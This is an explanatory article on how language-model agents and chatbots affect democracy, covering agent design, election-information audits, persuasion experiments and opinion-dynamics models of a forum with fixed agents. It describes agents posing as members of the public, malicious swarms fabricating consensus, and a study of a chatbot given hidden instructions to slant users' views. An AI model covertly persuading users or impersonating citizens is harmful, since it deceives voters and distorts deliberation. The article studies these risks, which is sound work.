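# Language-model agent societies and the influence of language models on democratic processes

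## What are language-model agents, and which parts of democracy could they affect?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built around such models. A language-model agent is a language model to which someone has given a goal, a memory and the means to act over many steps, for example by posting, searching or voting. These programs matter to democracy because much of politics is done in words. Citizens and politicians argue, campaign, petition, draft laws and explain themselves, and until recently only people could do any of that well.

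### From a language model to an agent

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes a language model as a mathematical function that takes in text, returns text and retains nothing from the exchange. A chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation only because the software around the model resends the earlier messages with each new one. The textbook calls this software the harness and defines an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness composes the text that the model receives, carries out whatever action the model's reply specifies, stores the result and starts the next round without waiting for a person.

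Suppose a town is arguing on its online forum about whether to close the high street to cars, and someone sets up an agent with the goal of arguing against the closure. The agent gets a persona, which is a description (age, views, history) of the person it should speak as. In this case, that person is a 58-year-old baker on the high street who worries about deliveries. Every ten minutes, the harness fetches the new posts and searches a file of notes for anything relevant. It finds a note from Tuesday, when a user called Tomas suggested that vans could come before nine and the agent answered that the bread isn't ready by then. Tomas has now asked when the bread *is* ready. The harness puts the persona, the goal, the note, the new posts and a list of permitted actions (reply, search, do nothing) into one text and sends it to the model. The model returns a short answer to Tomas, and the harness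 posts it and adds a line to the notes. If the new posts had been about parking fines, the model might have returned "do nothing", and the round would have ended there.

Nothing inside the model changed during any of this. A second later, the same model could run as a 24-year-old cyclist who wants the cars gone, given a few different lines of description and a different file of notes. This makes personas easy to create, but they specify little about a person. If the baker's description leaves out immigration and Tomas asks about it, the model will still produce an opinion, which has to come from its training. A model prior is the view or wording that a model tends towards on a topic, whatever persona it has.

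Memory takes more engineering than the persona does. The simplest method is to send the whole history every time, but models accept only a limited amount of text, and van Duijn and colleagues point out that the central computation grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the history roughly quadruples that computation. Designers therefore keep notes outside the model and retrieve a few at a time. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes how Park and colleagues did this for the inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town. Each agent's experiences go into a "memory stream", the language model scores them for importance and picks out those relevant to the moment, and the day's important memories feed a plan for the next day. A review of agent designs, *From Language to Action* (2025), finds that much the same loop is widely used, with a profile (the persona), memory, planning and action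 as its four parts. Memory shapes the plan and each action alters the memory, which alone can make two agents that start from the same persona behave differently over time.

Many such agents on one forum form an agent society, a population of language-model agents that interact repeatedly and can react to one another. The baker's post becomes part of the cyclist's input, and the cyclist's answer is added to the baker's notes, so the argument can develop in ways that nobody wrote into either persona. Agent societies exist in laboratories and in public, for example on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

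AI-made images and advertisements differ from agents because they are finished before anyone sees them and cannot take in a viewer's objection and return later with a better argument. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterm elections, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). That ratio implies that campaigns spent about $60,000 at most in 2024, so the multiple is large in large part because the 2024 total was so small. Neither the spending total nor the multiple measures how many agents took part in the campaign.

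### What a democracy has to do

Theorists disagree about what democracy is for, but any version of it requires citizens to form opinions and to deliberate, which means giving one another reasons and hearing the replies. It also requires some procedure that turns their preferences into decisions.

To form opinions and vote, citizens need reliable information about policies and candidates, and about practical matters such as the date of the election, the address of the polling station and which identity card to bring. They also need to hear independent opinions, because people treat the opinions of others as evidence. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the arithmetic behind this in 1785. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question and judge it separately, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 100 of them copy the first, the majority will be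 right only 60% of the time, the same as one person alone, although the show of hands looks just as impressive. Many political questions have no right answer in this sense, but copying still misleads people about how many others hold a view. Someone who reads forty posts against a policy should draw a different conclusion if one person wrote them all than if forty people did.

Deliberation also needs independent voices with roughly equal weight. A chair at a town meeting can stop one speaker from taking the whole evening. On a forum, a person who runs forty agents posing as bakers takes far more than a fair share of the discussion before anyone votes.

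When a democracy makes a decision, each person's vote must count equally. Someone must also answer for the decision, and voters must be able to remove that person. Few citizens have time to settle every question themselves, so every large democracy compromises. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) argues that democracies rely on intermediaries, such as parties and elected representatives, to collect, interpret and aggregate people's preferences. This saves effort but forces voters to choose between bundles of policies. Someone who likes one candidate's tax plan and the other's transport plan can't vote for just those two policies.

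### Five roles for language models

The first role is **adviser to a voter**. A citizen asks a chatbot how to register, or what a party proposes on housing, and uses the answer in forming an opinion. This role least requires an agent, since a model that answers one question and stops has no lasting goal and may need no memory. The role puts reliable information at risk on an unusual scale, because a popular chatbot with the wrong polling date misleads everyone who asks, far more people than a neighbour with the same mistake would. A slant in the chatbot's answers would spread in the same way. It would also make voters' opinions somewhat less independent, because people who had never met would be drawing on one source.

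Our baker plays the second role, **false member of the public**, if other users take it for a person. This role affects both opinion formation and deliberation. It damages independence first, because readers count the agent's view as another person's opinion. The extreme case is the malicious AI swarm, a coordinated set of AI-controlled accounts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that such swarms can infiltrate communities and fabricate consensus.

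A **mediator** works openly among people who are present. It might summarise a discussion, suggest a less hostile wording or draft a statement that both the shopkeepers and the cyclists could sign. The main worry is that a smooth draft may leave out an awkward minority and so deny them equal weight, even if most people in the room like the result. But the participants can read the draft and reject it, a check that the forum users don't have against a baker they believe to be real.

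A **representative** is an agent that deliberates or votes on behalf of a particular absent person, and so takes part in the decision itself. Gudiño-Rosero studies "digital twins", models fitted to a citizen's stated preferences so that they can act on questions the citizen has never considered. They would be used in what César Hidalgo in 2018 called augmented democracy, which falls between electing representatives and voting directly on everything. A twin could support one party's tax policy and another's bus policy, which a citizen can't do when voting for a single party. But it must represent the citizen accurately, and accountability is harder to establish when it doesn't. Citizens can vote out a bad member of parliament, but if a twin votes wrongly, the fault might lie with the citizen who set it up, the company that trained the model, the authority that counted the vote or an outsider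 who planted misleading text in its input.

**Simulated citizens** are agents that researchers place in an artificial town or electorate to study how opinions spread or how people might react to a policy, a method known as generative social simulation. They can affect a democracy only through people who act on the results, such as a campaign that uses a simulation to choose its slogan or a ministry that skips a public consultation because it has already run a synthetic one. If the simulation is wrong, real citizens are not heard and never learn that they should have been consulted.

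The boundaries between these roles depend more on the authority people give the software's output than on the software itself. Gudiño-Rosero used models fitted to Brazilian volunteers' policy choices to predict what each individual would choose and to improve an estimate of what the whole group preferred. A pollster could use such predictions as research, but if an election office counted them as ballots, they would become a form of representation.

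### The hopes and fears of 2024

*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) divides the possible effects into three classes and describes both fears and hopes for each. The 23 researchers who wrote it came from universities, civil society groups and AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It came out in August 2024, during a year in which countries with half the world's population held elections. *Nature Human Behaviour* published a later version in October 2025 as *The Impact of Advanced AI Systems on Democracy*.

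Their first class, epistemic effects, concerns whether citizens can make informed choices, and includes both opinion formation and deliberation. They feared bias, mass persuasion and floods of false content, but the experimental evidence was mixed. Messages written by GPT-3, already an old model by then, raised American voters' support for a smoking ban or tighter gun control by about 2 to 4%. Tailoring messages to the individual, the technique that had made the consultancy Cambridge Analytica notorious, brought no significant gain in any of the three studies that measured its effect on attitudes. Conversations with a model seemed more persuasive. Three rounds of exchange cut people's belief in conspiracy theories by up to 20%, and the effect could last two months. This result is a reason for hope as well as fear, since a model that can talk people out of a falsehood might also be able to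 talk them into one. In another experiment, a model suggested politer wording to Americans who were arguing about gun control. They accepted it about two thirds of the time, and the conversations improved when they did.

Summerfield and colleagues used "material effects" to mean effects on how elections and government operate. They cited a study in which more than half of the models' answers to practical questions about voting in the United States were inaccurate. They also worried about the volume of work that automated tools could create for officials. EagleAI, for example, lets activists file mass challenges to other people's voter registrations faster than officials can review them. The researchers also hoped that models could summarize the opinions of thousands of people for governments. In theory, they wrote, AI agents could even vote on behalf of the people affected by each decision.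 A pilot had tried something like this for allocating food donations, though the researchers called the use of such proxies in high-stakes settings controversial.

The third class, foundational effects, covers accountability and the distribution of power. If a policy fails and nobody can tell whether an official or a machine made the choice, voters don't know whom to punish. An airline had already tried to shift the blame for bad customer advice onto its chatbot. The authors also feared that AI would concentrate wealth in a few companies and control in a few governments, but hoped it might instead give citizens a say in far more of what governments do. Unlike the persuasion results, these are arguments about what could happen over many years, and no experiment had tested them.

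Fabricated videos circulated in several countries, some with hundreds of thousands of views, but Summerfield and colleagues found scant evidence that deepfakes, the most publicised fear of that year, had changed an election result. In December, Tuquero (2024) explained in *'Not the AI election'* why AI had not defined the American campaign. Summerfield and colleagues' overview discussed agents only briefly, mainly as "social bots" that spread falsehoods and as the proposed voting proxies.

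By late 2026 chatbots had become much better at answering basic questions about voting. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports an audit in which answers about who can vote, and when, where and how, were right about 92 to 95% of the time, though less often in Spanish. The 2024 study asked its own questions, so the two figures don't give an exact rate of improvement. Only 8% of American adults said they had asked a chatbot about the 2026 election, and the United States still had no federal law on AI in elections. The larger change was in the agents, which Schroeder and colleagues now described as able to coordinate with each other without a person directing each move.

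## How much can a chatbot change what voters know and think?

Eight percent of American adults, roughly 20 million people, said they were taking questions about the 2026 election to a chatbot, which makes the adviser's role the easiest one to study. Researchers can put voters' questions to the same chatbots and grade the answers. They can also pay people to talk politics with a chatbot and measure whether their opinions change, which they do a good deal in these conditions. But paid conversations can't show how much chatbots persuade people who use them for their own purposes, and an experiment from November 2026 suggests that the effect is far smaller.

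### Who asks, and for what

The 8% comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October, which Van Green (2026) describes in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*. About half of American adults use chatbots, so most users were not asking them about the election. In a May poll of 1,892 registered voters, described in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 15% said they planned to ask a chatbot about the election. What people planned in May is a poor guide to what they were doing in October, and registered voters presumably care more about elections than adults in general do.

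*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) also reports what those users were looking for. Of these users, 76% wanted candidates' positions and 71% wanted to check something they had heard elsewhere. Practical information about voting and suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for each drew 40%. The sample included only 427 such users, so each percentage could be off by almost six points.

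Requests for advice look much rarer in company records. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude during one week in late September. About 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics or social issues, broadly defined, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% included a request for a recommendation on whom or what to vote for. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026), by analysts at Free Systems, a newsletter about AI and politics, reports a similar result for conversations in April and May. Only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half produced an explanation.

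Pew's 40% and Anthropic's 0.01% can both be right, because Pew counted people and Anthropic counted conversations. Someone who asked about a Senate race once during the campaign would count in Pew's figure, but may have had hundreds of other conversations about things like recipes and spreadsheets. Pew's 40% applies to 8% of adults, so about 3% of adults, or some 8 million people, wanted help choosing.

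Use also rises sharply as the vote approaches. On Election Day, more than 5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, ten times the September share, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, but in judicial races and on ballot measures they were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or deciding. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) interviewed Robert Siebelink of Corona, California, who faced 61 candidates for governor as well as the less prominent races. He uploaded his ballot and asked Claude which candidates best matched his values. In a race for county judge, a voter like him has little news coverage to draw on and perhaps no prior opinion, so he may rely mostly on the chatbot's answer.

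### How accurate the answers are

Bode and Groome report 92 to 95% accuracy for practical questions, but that is the accuracy of a single answer, and a voter often needs several. If errors were independent, someone who asked five questions would get five correct answers 66 to 77% of the time. Errors probably aren't independent, since a chatbot is more likely to get one state's unusual rule wrong and repeat the error to everyone there who asks about it.

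*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), describes a test that could find such weak spots. ISD tested the default consumer models of six developers on voting in ten American states. For each state, it asked every model 15 ordinary questions about the time, place and manner of voting, plus five adversarial ones about past controversies or disputed claims. It asked each question in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. The models did worse in Spanish. ISD suggests that they have fewer Spanish sources to draw on, which would make their answers less precise.

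An answer can also mislead without containing an error. The States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI answers in two rounds. According to CyberScoop, users in six swing states collected nearly a thousand responses to basic questions, such as how to register or who was running. Between autumn 2025 and winter 2026, the rate of verifiable factual errors fell from 8.2% to zero for ChatGPT and from 6.9% to zero for Google. But ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates for nearly 90% of the questions about governors' races, so a voter who relied on it might never learn about a candidate she would have preferred.

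Accuracy seems to drop once the questions move from procedure to politics. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study by the company Forum AI, in which nearly 36% of the election answers from four leading chatbots contained at least one factual error. The result may differ from those of the other audits partly because this study counts a long answer as a failure if it contains a single error. But the questions also differ, since an official page can settle a question about polling hours but usually not one about a candidate's record.

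### How false material gets into an answer

A model's training ends before the public starts using it, so its training data can't include the result of last week's primary. Chatbots therefore search the web. The software around the model sends a query to a search engine, collects passages from the resulting pages and gives them to the model with the user's question. The model then uses all of this text to write an answer. When Anthropic tested two of its models on more than 600 versions of questions about the midterms, each model searched the web more than 90% of the time.

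Searching the web gives a chatbot newer information, but its answers then depend on whatever is online that day. This went wrong in the US Senate race in Texas in October 2026. Jessica Brandt, a former head of the American intelligence office that tracks foreign influence, describes what happened in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026). On 20 October, the day after early voting began, a video appeared in which a supposed former student accused the Democratic nominee, James Talarico, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The network analysis company Graphika linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group with a long history of fake whistleblower videos. The group had spread a similar accusation against Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota, in the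 previous election cycle.

The next morning NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI Overview in Google's search results all repeated the false claim, and the AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the matter. Lead Stories published a fact-check by Ed Payne, *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026), on 21 October. The real Zyon Lewis said he was not the man in the video, who had used his identity.

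Much of this was due to timing. For some hours after a new accusation appears, a search for the candidate's name and the accusation may find little except the pages spreading it. Researchers call this gap a data void. Search engines have had the same problem for years, but a list of links at least lets readers see that the sources are an unknown account and a couple of obscure websites. A chatbot turns the same material into a confident paragraph under Google's or Microsoft's name. Brandt wants chatbots to flag thin sourcing, as many search engines already do.

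It isn't clear that Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots, and Brandt thinks the group may simply have benefited from them. She doesn't say how many voters saw the chatbots' version or changed their vote because of it, so the case shows that the route exists and works quickly, but not that it affected the election.

Campaigns use the same route openly. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that strategists have begun to publish more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points. One person it quotes cautioned that the tools probably favour candidates who are already vocal in the local press and on social media. A campaign website with clear bullet points is not dishonest, but a chatbot's answer can lean towards one side because one campaign wrote more of the pages it draws on, even if nobody at the AI company intended that.

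### What the survey experiments found

Most studies of whether chatbots can persuade people use the same design. Researchers recruit people online, ask for their view on an issue, and randomly assign them either to talk with a chatbot told to change their mind or to do something unrelated. Then they ask about the issue again. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance can be attributed to the conversation.

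The largest such study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in *Science* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, tested which features of a chatbot make it persuasive. It covered nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered little, as did the size of the model. Further training aimed at persuasion mattered most, raising the effect by up to 51% in relative terms, which would turn a shift of 10 points into one of about 15. The choice of instructions raised the effect by up to 27%. Of the eight strategies tested, telling the model to rely on information worked best, beating a plain instruction to persuade by 2.26 percentage points, as Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) note in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*.

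Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 of the models' factual claims and found that the methods that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate. A plausible reason is that a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of good ones. According to the usage figures, most people want facts from a chatbot rather than advice, but if facts are what persuade people, someone who asks only for facts can still be persuaded.

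Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied candidates instead of policies in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025). Participants talked with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a real campaign. Among about 2,300 Americans in 2024, Trump supporters who talked with a pro-Harris model moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters who talked with a pro-Trump model moved 2.3 points towards him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, voters on the opposing side shifted by about 10 points. Conversations about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics also had large effects. In all three countries, the models that argued for candidates on the right made more false claims.

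Chen and colleagues tested whether chatbots persuade people more than the advertisements campaigns already buy. In August 2025 they assigned nearly 13,000 Americans to one of two issues. On in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants, participants watched an unrelated video, watched a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate, or talked with one of four models that argued in favour. The advocate's video raised support by 13.5 percentage points. The models raised it by 20.3 on average, ranging from 18.8 for xAI's Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. On the minimum wage, a technical fault blanked out the human video, so the researchers used the effect of an advertisement from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the samples. This gave an estimate of 5.9 points for the advertisement, compared with 13.6 for the models.

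These numbers are large, but there are reasons to discount them a little. The researchers classed people as either supporters or opponents and counted the undecided as opponents, so someone who moved from the middle of the scale to mild agreement counted as a full convert. The comparison also doesn't hold attention constant. The typical conversation contained 614 words from the chatbot, several times what an advocate can say in a minute, and the participants had signed up for a survey, whereas campaigns can show a video to people who never agreed to discuss anything.

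Chen and colleagues also tested the information-based instruction from the *Science* study, word for word. Across both of their experiments, the second with another 6,157 people and newer models, it made Claude and Grok more persuasive but the GPT models substantially less persuasive. So whether telling a chatbot to use many facts makes it more persuasive depends on the model, although in 2025 this had looked like a general rule. None of the chatbots in the first experiment refused to argue the side it was given.

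All these experiments ask people about their opinions, and people who report a new opinion to a researcher may not act on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues addressed this objection in *AI Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and found that chatbots can also influence what people do. This makes it more important to know how often such conversations happen outside experiments.

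People's perception of a chatbot also affects how much it persuades them. DiGiuseppe and Robison, in *Perceived Political Bias in Large Language Models Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), told some Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their party before it tried to correct an economic misconception they held. The warning reduced the correction's effect by more than a quarter. A reputation for bias therefore gives voters some protection against a slanted chatbot, but politicians can also give an unbiased chatbot that reputation, which makes its corrections less effective on their supporters.

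### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. This was easy to notice, but a company could be subtler by having its chatbot wait until the subject came up naturally. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot to test what effect this would have.

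They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The chatbot worked much like the commercial ones, with web search, voice and file uploads, and ran on two commercial-grade models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. People could bring along a summary of their preferences from the chatbot they normally used. For four weeks they simply got used to it, with small payments for tasks such as planning a trip. Then, in August 2026, the researchers divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups:

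- 1,422 people got a **stealth** version of the chatbot for eight weeks. Hidden instructions told it to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone.
- 1,106 people, the **control** group, got the ordinary version.
- 632 people also got the ordinary version, but at the end had one **overt** conversation, in a survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

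The chatbot had hidden instructions to mention basic income only when a conversation already touched on jobs, money, taxes or automation, and to make its case in passing, in a sentence or two. For example, someone who liked the idea and asked about warehouse robots might have received an otherwise ordinary answer with a remark that giving everyone cash would be very expensive.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income to give persuasion a good chance, since few Americans have firm views on it and it fits into everyday talk about work and money. They expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter the argument at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, and the share reached 60% by the end of the eight weeks. The chatbot never raised the argument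 with the other 40%, even though participants were paid for holding at least ten conversations a week.

At the end, the stealth group had moved 0.034 standard deviations towards the chatbot's side. The overt conversation moved people 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as far.

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, and researchers use it to compare effects across questions with different scales. Here one standard deviation was about 1.4 points on a scale from one to five, so the overt conversation moved the average person by about half a point and the stealth chatbot by a twentieth of a point. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations moves the person in the exact middle past another 14% of people, while a shift of 0.034 moves that person past about 1%.

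The researchers also treated one question, on a basic income of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot measure. The overt conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the stealth chatbot by 1. The 1-point shift could easily be zero, since the margin of error runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. Even the 0.034 is only just statistically significant, and that is on a one-sided test (for movement in one direction only), which the researchers had registered in advance.

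### Why the effect was so small

The obvious explanation is that many people never got the message. Suppose that the 40% who never met the argument didn't move at all. The whole average of 0.034 must then have come from the other 60%, who moved by

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.06 standard deviations.

Velez and colleagues get 0.068 with a slightly stricter method. They count only conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. Being in the stealth group raised the chance of having at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points, so they divide by 0.51. Both estimates are less than a fifth of 0.36, and going from 0.034 to 0.068 closes only about a tenth of the gap between the two kinds of persuasion.

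Repetition doesn't seem to explain the rest. The researchers replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict who would give the chatbot the most chances to persuade them. The top third went on to have 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third but were no more persuaded. However, they averaged only 1.9 such conversations, against 0.8 for the bottom third, so the experiment can't show what effect twenty would have.

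The models weren't too weak to persuade people either. In a separate test before the launch, a single conversation about basic income shifted people's views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

The form of the message is a more likely explanation. The sentences that named basic income totalled about 54 words in a typical stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one, and they appeared during a discussion of something else. Someone who wants help with a household budget has little reason to think about welfare policy. A smaller experiment within the main one supports this explanation. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid people to discuss social media and gave some of them a chatbot with a similar instruction to present it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations. So a discreet instruction can work reasonably well when the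 conversation is about the subject being promoted.

Time may also account for some of the tenfold gap. The researchers measured the overt effect straight after the conversation, whereas a stealth remark might be weeks old by the final survey and its effect may have partly faded. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening within the last 24 hours, the stealth effect was 0.099, about three times the overall figure. That is only weak evidence of fading, because these people selected themselves by what they chose to talk about. But the social media effect had also shrunk, to 0.101, after three weeks. Velez and colleagues had planned to survey everyone again a month later, which would have shown how much of the 0.36 effect remained, but they dropped the plan because the stealth effect was so small.

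### What a slanted chatbot could still do

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a political argument. The evidence for this is good. These paid experiments measure what happens once a persuasive conversation has begun, but people rarely begin one in ordinary use. In the months before the midterms, only about 0.7% of conversations on the researchers' own platform concerned the election.

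They also argue that covert persuasion would hurt a company commercially, but the evidence for this is weaker. People in the stealth group rated the chatbot as a little more biased and were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. But they trusted it as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages. The researchers paid participants for every week with ten conversations, so they had little reason to leave. A real company's users could switch to a rival more easily, or they might not notice anything.

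The experiment covered only one issue, and it may overstate or understate how much chatbots can influence voters. A passing remark should achieve even less on abortion or a presidential race, where people have already made up their minds, and the payments and economic news digest created more opportunities for such remarks than ordinary use would. But participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have put them on guard. The researchers also changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could train the model to persuade, which was the most effective method in the *Science* study, or a campaign could try to influence the pages that the model reads.

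A small effect can still decide a close race. Suppose that a fifth of voters use the same slanted chatbot and that it moves one in a hundred of them from one candidate to the other. That is 0.2% of the electorate, and because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, the margin changes by 0.4 points. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about a quarter of a point. The one-point effect assumed here may be zero, and it comes from a policy question, where opinions are softer than they are about candidates. But the example shows why the number of people who use one model matters as much as the strength of each conversation. Rival campaigns' advertisements at least partly cancel out, whereas a slant in one popular model pushes all its users the same way, and nobody on the other side knows there is a slant to respond to.

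Outsiders can look for a chatbot's attempts to persuade voters because those attempts have to appear in its answers. Auditors can ask it the same questions every week and check whether the answers change. Velez and colleagues point out that a broad slant to the left or right would be easier to detect than a campaign on one topic, because it would show up on many topics.

The stealth chatbot in this experiment had to wait for an opening and then keep its remark short. By contrast, a voter who uploads a ballot and asks about six judicial candidates raises the subject, wants a full answer and may have no prior opinion to overcome. This exchange is closer to the overt conversation than to a passing remark, except that the voter assumes the chatbot is neutral. Such requests are a tiny share of what people ask chatbots, but they are concentrated in contests that a few hundred votes can decide.

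## How do opinions spread in a group, and how much can a few fixed voices change?

Voters persuaded by a chatbot talk to other people, so a small effect on individuals could grow or die out as it passes through a group. Opinion dynamics uses mathematics or simulation to study how members of a group change one another's opinions. Its basic models can be worked out by hand. They give very different predictions for groups with a few fixed voices, which are members who keep influencing others but never change their own position (often called "stubborn agents" or "zealots").

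Suppose 100 accounts are arguing about the high street on the town forum. Each account has an opinion between 0 (close the street to cars) and 1 (keep it open). Ninety-five belong to residents, whose average opinion is 0.40, so they lean towards closing it. The other five are agents like the baker, and they stay at 1 whatever anyone replies.

### If everyone averages

The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed the best-known model in *Reaching a Consensus* in 1974. As Wolitzky (2022) explains in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, each person repeatedly takes a weighted average of their own opinion and their neighbours', and the weights never change:

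x_i(t+1) = a_i1 x_1(t) + a_i2 x_2(t) + … + a_in x_n(t)

Here x_i(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and a_ij is the weight that person i gives to person j. Each person's weights add up to 1.

If every resident reads all 100 accounts and weights them equally, the residents' average m changes in each round to

m′ = 0.95m + 0.05 × 1.

The first round raises the average from 0.40 to 0.43. Each round removes 5% of the remaining distance to 1, so the average passes 0.5 in the fourth round, reaches about 0.64 after ten and tends to 1. A single agent among 99 residents would also eventually bring everyone to 1, but more slowly; the average would be 0.46 after ten rounds. The number of agents affects only the speed, and the residents' initial opinions don't affect where they end up.

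Real populations don't behave like this. *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), describes an analysis of the European Social Survey in which the spread of opinions varied less from year to year than between countries or topics. Individuals often changed their answers, but the population rarely came close to consensus.

### If people copy one another, and both sides have fixed voices

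The voter model (Holley and Liggett, 1975) allows only two opinions. A randomly chosen person copies another randomly chosen person, and this repeats indefinitely. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) added fixed voices. On the forum, 38 of the 95 residents would start in favour of cars, and the expected share would then rise almost exactly as it does under averaging, to about 0.64 after an average of ten turns per account.

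Mobilia and colleagues wanted to explain why elections never end in unanimity, so they also put fixed voices on both sides. The long-run average share for one side is then

its fixed voices ÷ all fixed voices.

If five of the residents would never accept cars, they balance the five agents, and opinion in the forum fluctuates around an even split, whatever the other 90 people thought at first. If only two residents are that stubborn, the agents' side averages five sevenths of the forum, or 71%. Real people who never change their minds therefore protect a group against artificial agents, at least in this model. The swings around the average shrink as the absolute number of fixed voices grows, so a few dozen can steady opinion even in a very large population.

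That result assumes that anyone can meet anyone. *Does a Single Zealot Affect an Infinite Group of Voters?* shows that when people are influenced only by their neighbours on a higher-dimensional grid, a single fixed voice can't always reach everybody.

### If people hold on to their first opinion

Universal agreement came out of so many early models that Robert Abelson wondered in 1964 "what on earth one must assume" to get a divided community. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, gave one answer. In their model, the conditions that produced a person's first opinion keep acting on that person in every later round. A resident who can't walk far has the same reason to want cars on the high street after ten rounds of argument as before. In a common form of the model, person i gives a weight g_i to that first opinion and the rest to everyone's current opinions:

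x_i(t+1) = g_i x_i(0) + (1 − g_i) × [a_i1 x_1(t) + … + a_in x_n(t)]

With g_i = 0 this is DeGroot's formula, and with g_i = 1 the person is a fixed voice. If every resident gives half their weight to their first opinion, the forum's average follows

m′ = 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × (0.95m + 0.05) = 0.225 + 0.475m.

It stops changing when m′ equals m, which happens at 0.225 ÷ 0.525, or about 0.43. Five agents that would have converted the whole forum now move it by three points out of a hundred, however long they keep posting.

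Hegselmann and Krause's *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (2002) includes an example from Friedkin and Johnsen that shows the same effect with unequal weights. Four people start at 25, 25, 75 and 85, and the third never changes position. Under DeGroot's rule, all four would end at 75. With anchoring, they settle at 60, 60, 75 and 75, so disagreement persists even when one person has a lot of influence.

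### If people ignore views far from their own

Hegselmann and Krause developed another answer to Abelson's question, known as bounded confidence. Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues arrived at a similar model independently in 2000, according to Lorenz (2007), in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*. In Hegselmann and Krause's version, each person averages only the opinions that lie within a distance ε of their own:

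x_i(t+1) = the average of x_j(t) over every j with |x_i(t) − x_j(t)| ≤ ε

If all the residents start at 0.40 and ε is 0.23, agents at 1 have no effect. A better test varies the residents' opinions, with 19 residents at each of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which keeps the average at 0.40. In the first round, only the residents at 0.8 are close enough to hear the agents. But they also hear the residents at 0.6, and the combined influence moves them down to 0.73. That puts them out of the agents' range, and nobody hears the agents for the rest of the discussion. The residents end up agreeing on about 0.405.

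If the same five agents are placed at 0.6 instead, most residents are within range of them from the start. The others drift into range within a few rounds, and everyone ends at 0.6. These moderate agents shift the town's opinion by 20 points, compared with half a point for the extreme ones.

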